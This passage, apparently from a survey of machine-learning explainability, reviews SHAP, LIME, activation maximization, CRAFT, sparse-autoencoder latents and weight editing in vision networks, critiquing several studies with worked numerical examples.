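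Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this works in general. If a column's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that each occur somewhere in the data, even if never together, the model's output doesn't depend on that column for any of those combinations. The reverse also holds. If the average is small but above zero, they prove a limit on how much removing the column can change the output. A similar guarantee covers KernelSHAP's estimates, even when they are far from the true Shapley values, as long as KernelSHAP runs entirely on the shuffled data.

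A low average SHAP value can make it safe to drop a column from an existing model. People who select columns usually want to train a new model, though, and a high average doesn't show that the new model would need the column. If a bank stores income in two identical columns, for example, a model may rely on both, and both will have high SHAP values, but a new model trained without one of them would predict just as well.

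The simplest alternative is to retrain the model without the column and compare both models on new data. This measures the loss of accuracy directly and needs no value function. It becomes slow when there are hundreds of columns or the model takes a long time to train, and SHAP can then shortlist the columns to test.

### LIME on lung scans

LIME is popular in medical imaging because a doctor can compare the highlighted regions with anatomy. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks to recognise lung cancer in CT scans: a small convolutional network (97.91% accuracy), a ResNet50 (98.61%) and a vision transformer (93.75%). For each scan, they divided the image into superpixels once and ran LIME on all three networks with 1,000 altered copies, so they could compare the scores region by region.

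The networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach nearly identical diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning.

That may be true, but the low correlations could also come from LIME. With a limited number of random copies, two runs on the same network can give different scores. If the correlation between two such runs were only 0.3 on these scans, a correlation of 0.25 between networks would mean that they relied on much the same regions. Repeating LIME on each network would settle this with little extra work. Comparing two ResNets trained from different starting values would also show how much disagreement to expect between networks of the same design.

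The second finding is that the highlighted regions lay mostly inside the lungs when a prediction was right and mostly outside them when it was wrong. If this held up, doctors could use it to recognise doubtful predictions. But the three accuracies are consistent with 3, 2 and 9 errors among 144 scans, so the pattern is based on about 14 wrong predictions. It would also be a useful warning sign only if correct predictions rarely relied on regions outside the lungs, and the study doesn't report how often they did.

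Researchers have simpler ways than LIME to test whether a network relies on something outside the lungs. They can black out everything except the lungs and see whether the diagnosis changes, or try the network on scans from another hospital. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a pneumonia detector had learned to use marks specific to each hospital's X-rays. LIME is more useful earlier, when nobody knows which part of the image to suspect.

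### Why the scores don't tell anyone what to change

Doctors and patients usually want to know what to do about a risk, and both uses of local surrogates are of limited help with this. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe another model, which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. This pattern was real in the model's data, where patients with asthma did better because doctors treated them more aggressively.

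An accurate attribution for this model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A hospital that used it to guide treatment might treat asthma patients less urgently and seriously harm them, because urgent treatment is the reason for their good results.

A feature can also have a SHAP value of zero even though it affects the real outcome. Suppose a model predicts lung disease from smoking and a breathing test. If the test already reflects the damage from smoking, the model may not use the smoking column. The column then has a SHAP value of zero and is safe to drop, but the patient should still stop smoking because it damages the lungs.

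The scores don't show what else would change for the patient, as with the loan applicant's change of address. To turn them into advice, a researcher needs causal assumptions, such as that certain factors influence others and that nothing important is missing from the data. Running LIME or SHAP with more samples doesn't remove the need for any of these assumptions, though a randomized trial can replace many of them.

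### Activation maximization in a vision network

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues used activation maximization to study CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. Using both synthetic images and dataset examples, they found neurons that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responded to photos of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

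If the same neuron in CLIP responds to an object and to its written name, writing that name on a different object might make CLIP misclassify it. When researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

The experiment with the apple is much stronger evidence than the pictures that led to it, because it tests a prediction on a real photo. The synthetic images may not have been necessary, since dataset examples also included both photos and writing, and anyone who saw them could have had the same idea. But the synthetic images did make it harder to dismiss the writing as something that happened to appear in the photos.

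### Synthetic images shown to real neurons

Neuroscientists have a better reason to synthesize images. They can record a living neuron's responses to only a limited number of pictures, which may not include the one that activates it most. They also can't compute the neuron's gradient directly, so they train a network to predict its responses and then synthesize an image that maximizes the prediction.

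Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this for the primary visual cortex of mice:

1. Show the mouse many natural images and record the responses of thousands of neurons.
2. Train a network to predict each neuron's response to an image.
3. Use gradient ascent to find the image with the highest predicted response for a chosen neuron.
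4. Show that image to the same mouse and record the same neuron again.

Many of the synthetic images had corners, curves or more complicated textures, unlike Gabor patches, the blurred patches of parallel stripes that such neurons were generally thought to respond to best. In the final step, the synthetic images activated the neurons more strongly than the control images did, including the best Gabor patches.

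Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, obtained a similar result in monkeys, in a later visual area called V4. Their images made many of the recorded sites more active than natural images had. They also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

In these experiments, neurons responded more strongly to the synthetic image than to the obvious alternatives, a natural image or a Gabor patch. The experiments also avoid a weakness of activation maximization in artificial networks, where the same unit is used both to find the image and to test it, so a meaningless pattern can pass. The researchers instead searched for the image using a model of the neuron, then tested it on the neuron itself. A pattern that activated the model only because of a quirk in the model would probably have failed in the animal.

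The predictive network from the second step is a better guide to a neuron's moderate responses than the synthetic image, because the researchers can test the network's predictions on any new image.

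## Explanations that combine the three methods

The experiments on living neurons paired a synthetic image with a separate test on the neuron itself. Researchers also combine explanations of artificial networks. A dictionary supplies the components, an attribution gives their shares in one output, and synthetic images or dataset examples help researchers name them. For the terrier photo, a combined explanation might be that fur raised the "dog" score by 7 points and straps raised it by 3. People can learn more from this than from a heatmap, but it can be wrong about the components, their shares or their names.

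### CRAFT and the importance of concepts

In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision networks, Fel (2024) reports that heatmaps helped people find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. One possible reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image affect a network's output but not what the network detects there. CRAFT is meant to identify what the network detects.

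Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe in *CRAFT* how a ResNet50 classified a photo of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap can only mark regions of the photo. CRAFT found two influential components, or concepts, and showed where each appeared. The researchers named them "dirt", which is common in photos of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. The network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers during training.

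The method splits the network at one layer. The first part, g, turns an image into activations, and the second part, h, turns the activations into a label score. CRAFT then works as follows:

1. Cut photos of one class into crops, run g on each crop, and stack the activations into a matrix A with one row per crop.
2. Find two smaller matrices, U and W, with A ≈ UW and no negative entries in either. Each row of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop.
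3. Vary the amounts in U, run h on the result, and measure how much of the variation in the score comes from each concept.
4. Trace each concept back to the pixels that produce it.

Step 2 is non-negative matrix factorization, which suits layers that end in a ReLU. With this method, concepts can only add to an activation, never cancel one another. CRAFT can also repeat the factorization at an earlier layer to split a concept that seems to mix several things. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) mentions this recursive extraction in its summary of CRAFT. Step 3 measures variation, which has no sign, so a high importance for "dirt" doesn't by itself show whether dirt raised or lowered the "shovel" score.

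Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, generalize this. They treat the extraction of concepts as dictionary learning, and the estimation of their importance as attribution with concepts in place of pixels. Several familiar methods then solve the same problem, A ≈ UW, under different constraints:

| Method | Amounts (U) | Directions (W) |
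|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | One entry per row is 1 and the rest are 0 | Averages of real activations |
| Principal component analysis | Any values | At right angles to one another |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | No negative values | No negative values |
| Sparse autoencoder | Computed by a trained encoder, mostly zero | Usually of length one |

This lets researchers compare dictionaries on the same measures and combine any dictionary with any attribution method. The choice of attribution method hardly matters when h is linear. If h(a) = w · a + k, a concept with direction d and amount c adds c(w · d) to the score, regardless of the other concepts. Zeroing the concept, computing its Shapley value against a baseline of zero, and multiplying its amount by the gradient all give this number. The methods can disagree only when non-linear layers remain between the dictionary and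 the output.

### Scoring latents, and what "absent" means for them

Researchers compute Shapley or LIME-style scores for SAE latents by masking the latent activations instead of the image. They then decode the masked activations and run the network's later layers on the result, as they do when ablating a latent.

Suppose the terrier photo activates two latents, "fur" (F) at 2 and "straps" (S) at 3, and the later layers compute a "dog" score of 2F + F × S. An absent latent could be set to zero or replaced by values from other photos. Assume both latents average 1 in those photos and vary independently.

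| Latents present | Score if absent means zero | Average score if absent means other photos' values |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 |
| Fur | 4 | 6 |
| Straps | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If removed latents are set to zero, the Shapley values are 7 for fur and 3 for straps. If they are instead given their values from other photos, the Shapley values are 4 and 3, which add up to the 7 points this photo scores above the average. A LIME surrogate with a narrow kernel that sets removed latents to zero gives 10 for fur and 6 for straps, which are the drops in score from removing each latent on its own.

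*MinShap* (2026) sets absent latents to zero, while *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) averages over their values. Zero is less arbitrary for a latent than black is for a patch of a photo, because most latents are at zero on most inputs. Using zero also saves computation, because removing a latent that is already at zero can't change the output, so only the active latents need scores. But the absence of a concept then never gets any credit. If a photo scores high for "dog" partly because it contains no teapot handle, only the averaging version can show it.

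*MinShap* also assumes that a latent which adds nothing to a small set of latents will add nothing to a larger one, because an SAE represents activations as sums and its latents should therefore act almost additively. The example breaks this assumption, since straps add nothing alone but add 6 points once fur is present. This can happen because later layers can combine the latents nonlinearly. The assumption is safest just before the final linear layer.

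### SALVE: from a latent to an edited network

*SALVE*, by Vegard Flovik, goes a step further and changes the network's parameters. Flovik trained autoencoders on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of photos in ten classes. The autoencoders read a single vector per photo from close to the final layer, with 512 numbers for the ResNet and 768 for the transformer. They have an L1 penalty but no ReLU or other threshold, so their latents can be negative and are rarely exactly zero.

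For each class, Flovik picked the latent with the largest average activation, positive or negative. He then examined it with activation maximization and with Grad-FAM, a heatmap method that shows which regions of a real photo activate the latent. Grad-FAM uses the gradient of the latent's activation, whereas the older Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a label score. For the "golf ball" latent, activation maximization turned noise into round shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. In one golf photo, the Grad-FAM heatmaps for weaker latents highlighted the ball's surface and parts of the club.

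To test a latent's effect, Flovik edited the weights of the final layer:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ connects activation j to label i, cⱼ is the jth entry of the latent's direction, and α sets the strength. The minus sign suppresses the latent and the plus sign enhances it.

One photo from outside the dataset showed both a church and a golf ball, and the ResNet classified it as a church. Suppressing the "church" latent changed the prediction to "golf ball", and so did enhancing the "golf ball" latent. On the test set, suppressing the "church" latent cut accuracy on churches to near zero and barely affected other classes. The transformer gave similar results.

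Two baselines removed the "church" class equally well. One steered along the latent's direction. The other, adapted from a method for editing facts in language models, used the activation from a single church photo and no autoencoder. Lowering the "church" score by a large constant would also stop the network from answering "church". Removing a class is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the right components.

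One latent was shared between classes, and the photos that activated it most showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left accuracy on churches largely unchanged, and enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. The pictures alone could not have revealed this difference between the classes. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognize churches from other evidence, such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws moved slightly in the opposite direction, which he attributes to a spurious negative correlation in the network.

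However, the edit weakens everything that passes through the same activations as the latent, because it uses the size of each cⱼ and ignores its sign. Take the earlier directions for fur, (0.6, 0.8), and straps, (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles. A label with the weights (0.8, −0.6) depends only on straps and gives a pure straps activation a score of 1. Suppressing fur with α = 1 multiplies the two weights by 0.4 and 0.2, and the score falls to about 0.33. Subtracting the fur direction from the activation would have left the score at 1. The effect on chain saws could be a side effect of this kind. Steering avoids the problem, so repeating the tower experiment with steering would help to distinguish the two explanations.

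The edit also complicates Flovik's measure of how much a class relies on a latent. This measure is the smallest α that brings the class's score, excluding its constant term, to zero. Suppose two activations contribute 3 and 1 to the score, and the latent's entries for them are 0.5 and 0.1. The edit removes the first contribution at α = 2 but the second only at α = 10, so the threshold is 10, determined by the activation that the latent uses least. A linear approximation gives 4/1.6 = 2.5 instead. Flovik treats this approximation as a lower bound and finds that the approximation's assumption fails for most cases in the transformer.

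Ten autoencoders trained from different random seeds learned different latents, but suppressing the main "church" latent of each gave nearly identical accuracy curves. The finding about churches therefore doesn't depend on the random seed, but the experiment can't show which of the ten sets of latents is right. The network's own training mattered more than the seed. With batches of 8 to 16 photos during fine-tuning, Flovik could suppress every class, but with batches of 64 to 128 he could fully suppress only some.

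On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the latents overlapped more. One was strongly active for babies, boys and girls. Suppressing a latent for aquarium fish worked at moderate strength but disturbed other classes at higher strength. Steering along the same latent had almost the same effects, so Flovik attributes the problem more to the dictionary than to the edit.

### A framework from pixels to concepts to decisions

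*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) takes as its basic unit the activation vector at one position in a layer, paired with a map of the pixels that produced it. The paper uses these maps to explain single predictions and to label both SAE latents and the nodes of a graph that links concepts in successive layers.

The maps are most useful for latents in vision transformers. Because of attention, the patch where a latent is most active may not contain what activated it. One latent, labelled "despair", was most active on an irrelevant piece of background, while the map highlighted spilled pills. Another seemed to activate at arbitrary places until the maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. To check the maps, the researchers inserted patches into a blank image in the maps' order of importance.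 The latent's activation generally recovered faster than when they inserted patches in order of the patches' own activations. This test supports the maps as explanations of what activates a latent, but not the names people gave the latents.

For the graph, Kim and colleagues needed a dictionary for each layer of a ResNet50. In six of the eight layers tested, the SAE's reconstruction error was 1.25 to 1.90 times as large as the activation itself, which is worse than replacing every activation with zero. K-means had errors of 0.37 to 0.69 and did better in those six layers, so the researchers used it instead. Poor training could explain the SAEs' large errors, so these results don't show that SAEs can't work on this network.

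The framework therefore describes the methods in shared terms but does not link them into a single explanation. The SAE latents come from CLIP's vision transformer, while the concept graph describes a ResNet50 and uses clusters instead of latents. The graph also explains an approximation of the ResNet50. To score a link, the researchers rebuild a layer's activation from its concepts, discard the error and run the next layers on the result. They then delete concepts in order of importance and check how fast the later concept fades. Integrated Gradients gave the best ordering on 100 images. But even an error of 0.5 leaves out a quarter of the activation's squared length, which the real network still uses.

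### Where errors enter and which test finds them

Errors accumulate across the three steps. If the components, the shares and the names were each right for 90% of latents, and the errors were independent, all three would be right for about 73%. The errors are also hard to notice, because a later step can work perfectly on the faulty result of an earlier one.

Suppose a layer represents fur along its first axis, the photo's activation is (4, 0), and the "dog" score is twice the first number, or 8. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees splits the activation into two latents of about 2.83 each, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The attribution gives each latent exactly 4 points, and ablating either one lowers the score by 4, as predicted, but neither latent corresponds to a concept. Ablation only tests how the score is divided among the latents of a given dictionary. Testing the dictionary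 itself requires another method, such as the comparison with random directions or the retraining with another seed described earlier.

A direction can be misnamed even when it comes from labelled examples. *Probing the Probes* trained linear probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", on activations from a ResNet50. For each concept, the researchers then collected photos that the probe had wrongly accepted and trained a second probe to recognize them. For "horse", these were photos without a horse. The second probes still averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine of 0.62. Some of that similarity is expected, because the second probes were trained on the original probes' errors, but the accuracy shows that a direction for a horse's usual surroundings can be mistaken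 for a direction for horses.

The same mistake can happen with dataset examples and synthetic images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) names a vision latent after the concept that recurs in its top images, and found one latent that was most active for gull-like birds. Photos of gulls often include sea or sky, so images of gulls away from the sea, and of the sea with no gulls, would test the name better. In language models, *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that activate an SAE latent and compares the results with those of dataset searches. A generated prompt can remove accidental context, but people still have to test the name on new text.

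Reconstruction error changes the total divided among the latents. If the original activation gives a "dog" score of 12 and the rebuilt one gives 10, the latents' scores account only for the 10, leaving 2 points unassigned. Researchers can add the error to every altered activation, which moves its effect into the baseline, or give the error its own score. A separate score is more informative because a large one shows that the named latents miss much of what affects the output.

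| Link | Typical failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Exact credit for arbitrary directions | Repeat the whole analysis with random directions and with other seeds |
| Attribution | Wrong shares for real components | Ablate or steer single latents and groups of latents, keeping the reconstruction error |
| Name | A real component with the wrong label | Predict its activation on new inputs that have the named concept without its usual context, and the reverse |
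| Reconstruction | Part of the output has no owner | Compare the outputs for the original and the rebuilt activation |

Few studies test every link. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests the attribution link for a language model that classifies the sentiment of short texts, by comparing SHAP and two gradient methods with the effects of ablation and steering. SHAP's near-chance result on removed words, mentioned earlier, shows why this link needs testing even though Shapley values have an axiomatic basis. Chorna and colleagues use probes at each layer to build a graph of concepts and classes. Its edges show, for example, how often a probe detects "snow" in photos of huskies. This is evidence that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

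### The same mathematics for inputs, data and components

Zhang and colleagues propose unifying attribution to input features, training examples and model components such as neurons. They show that all three kinds of attribution use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For example, LIME fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered inputs, Datamodels fits one to the outputs of networks trained on different subsets of the data, and COAR fits one to the outputs of a network with different components removed. All three kinds also use the Shapley value.

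| What gets the score | What "absent" means | What a high score claims |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of the photo | The network sees an altered photo | This patch raised the score |
| A training photo | Someone trains the network again without it | Training on this photo raised the score |
| A neuron or latent | The network runs with it removed or replaced | This component raised the score |

Suppose the harness patch, a training photo of a dog in a harness and the "straps" latent all have a Shapley value of 3. Each value predicts the result of a different experiment, and none of them implies another. Retraining without the photo could change the layer so much that the "straps" latent no longer exists.

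The best argument for the proposal is that the shared mathematics brings shared problems. If a dataset contains two copies of a photo, removing either one may change little, and the same is true of two latents that carry the same information. In both cases, someone who removes one item at a time would conclude that neither matters. Better sampling methods or treatments of redundancy in one field could therefore help the others. Zhang and colleagues also point out that different attributions can complement each other, for example when scores for input features look harmless but some neurons encode a biased pattern.

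The unification is only partial, despite the common formulas. The researchers only hypothesize that local function approximation, which covers LIME and KernelSHAP, extends to the other two fields. Even under that hypothesis, data attribution would approximate the network's trained weights, while the other two kinds of attribution would approximate its predictions. The researchers also acknowledge that SAE-based methods fall outside their three groups of techniques. An SAE creates the components that an attribution method then scores, so it has to come first and needs separate evidence. Activation maximization doesn't fit the scheme either, because it doesn't divide an output among anything.
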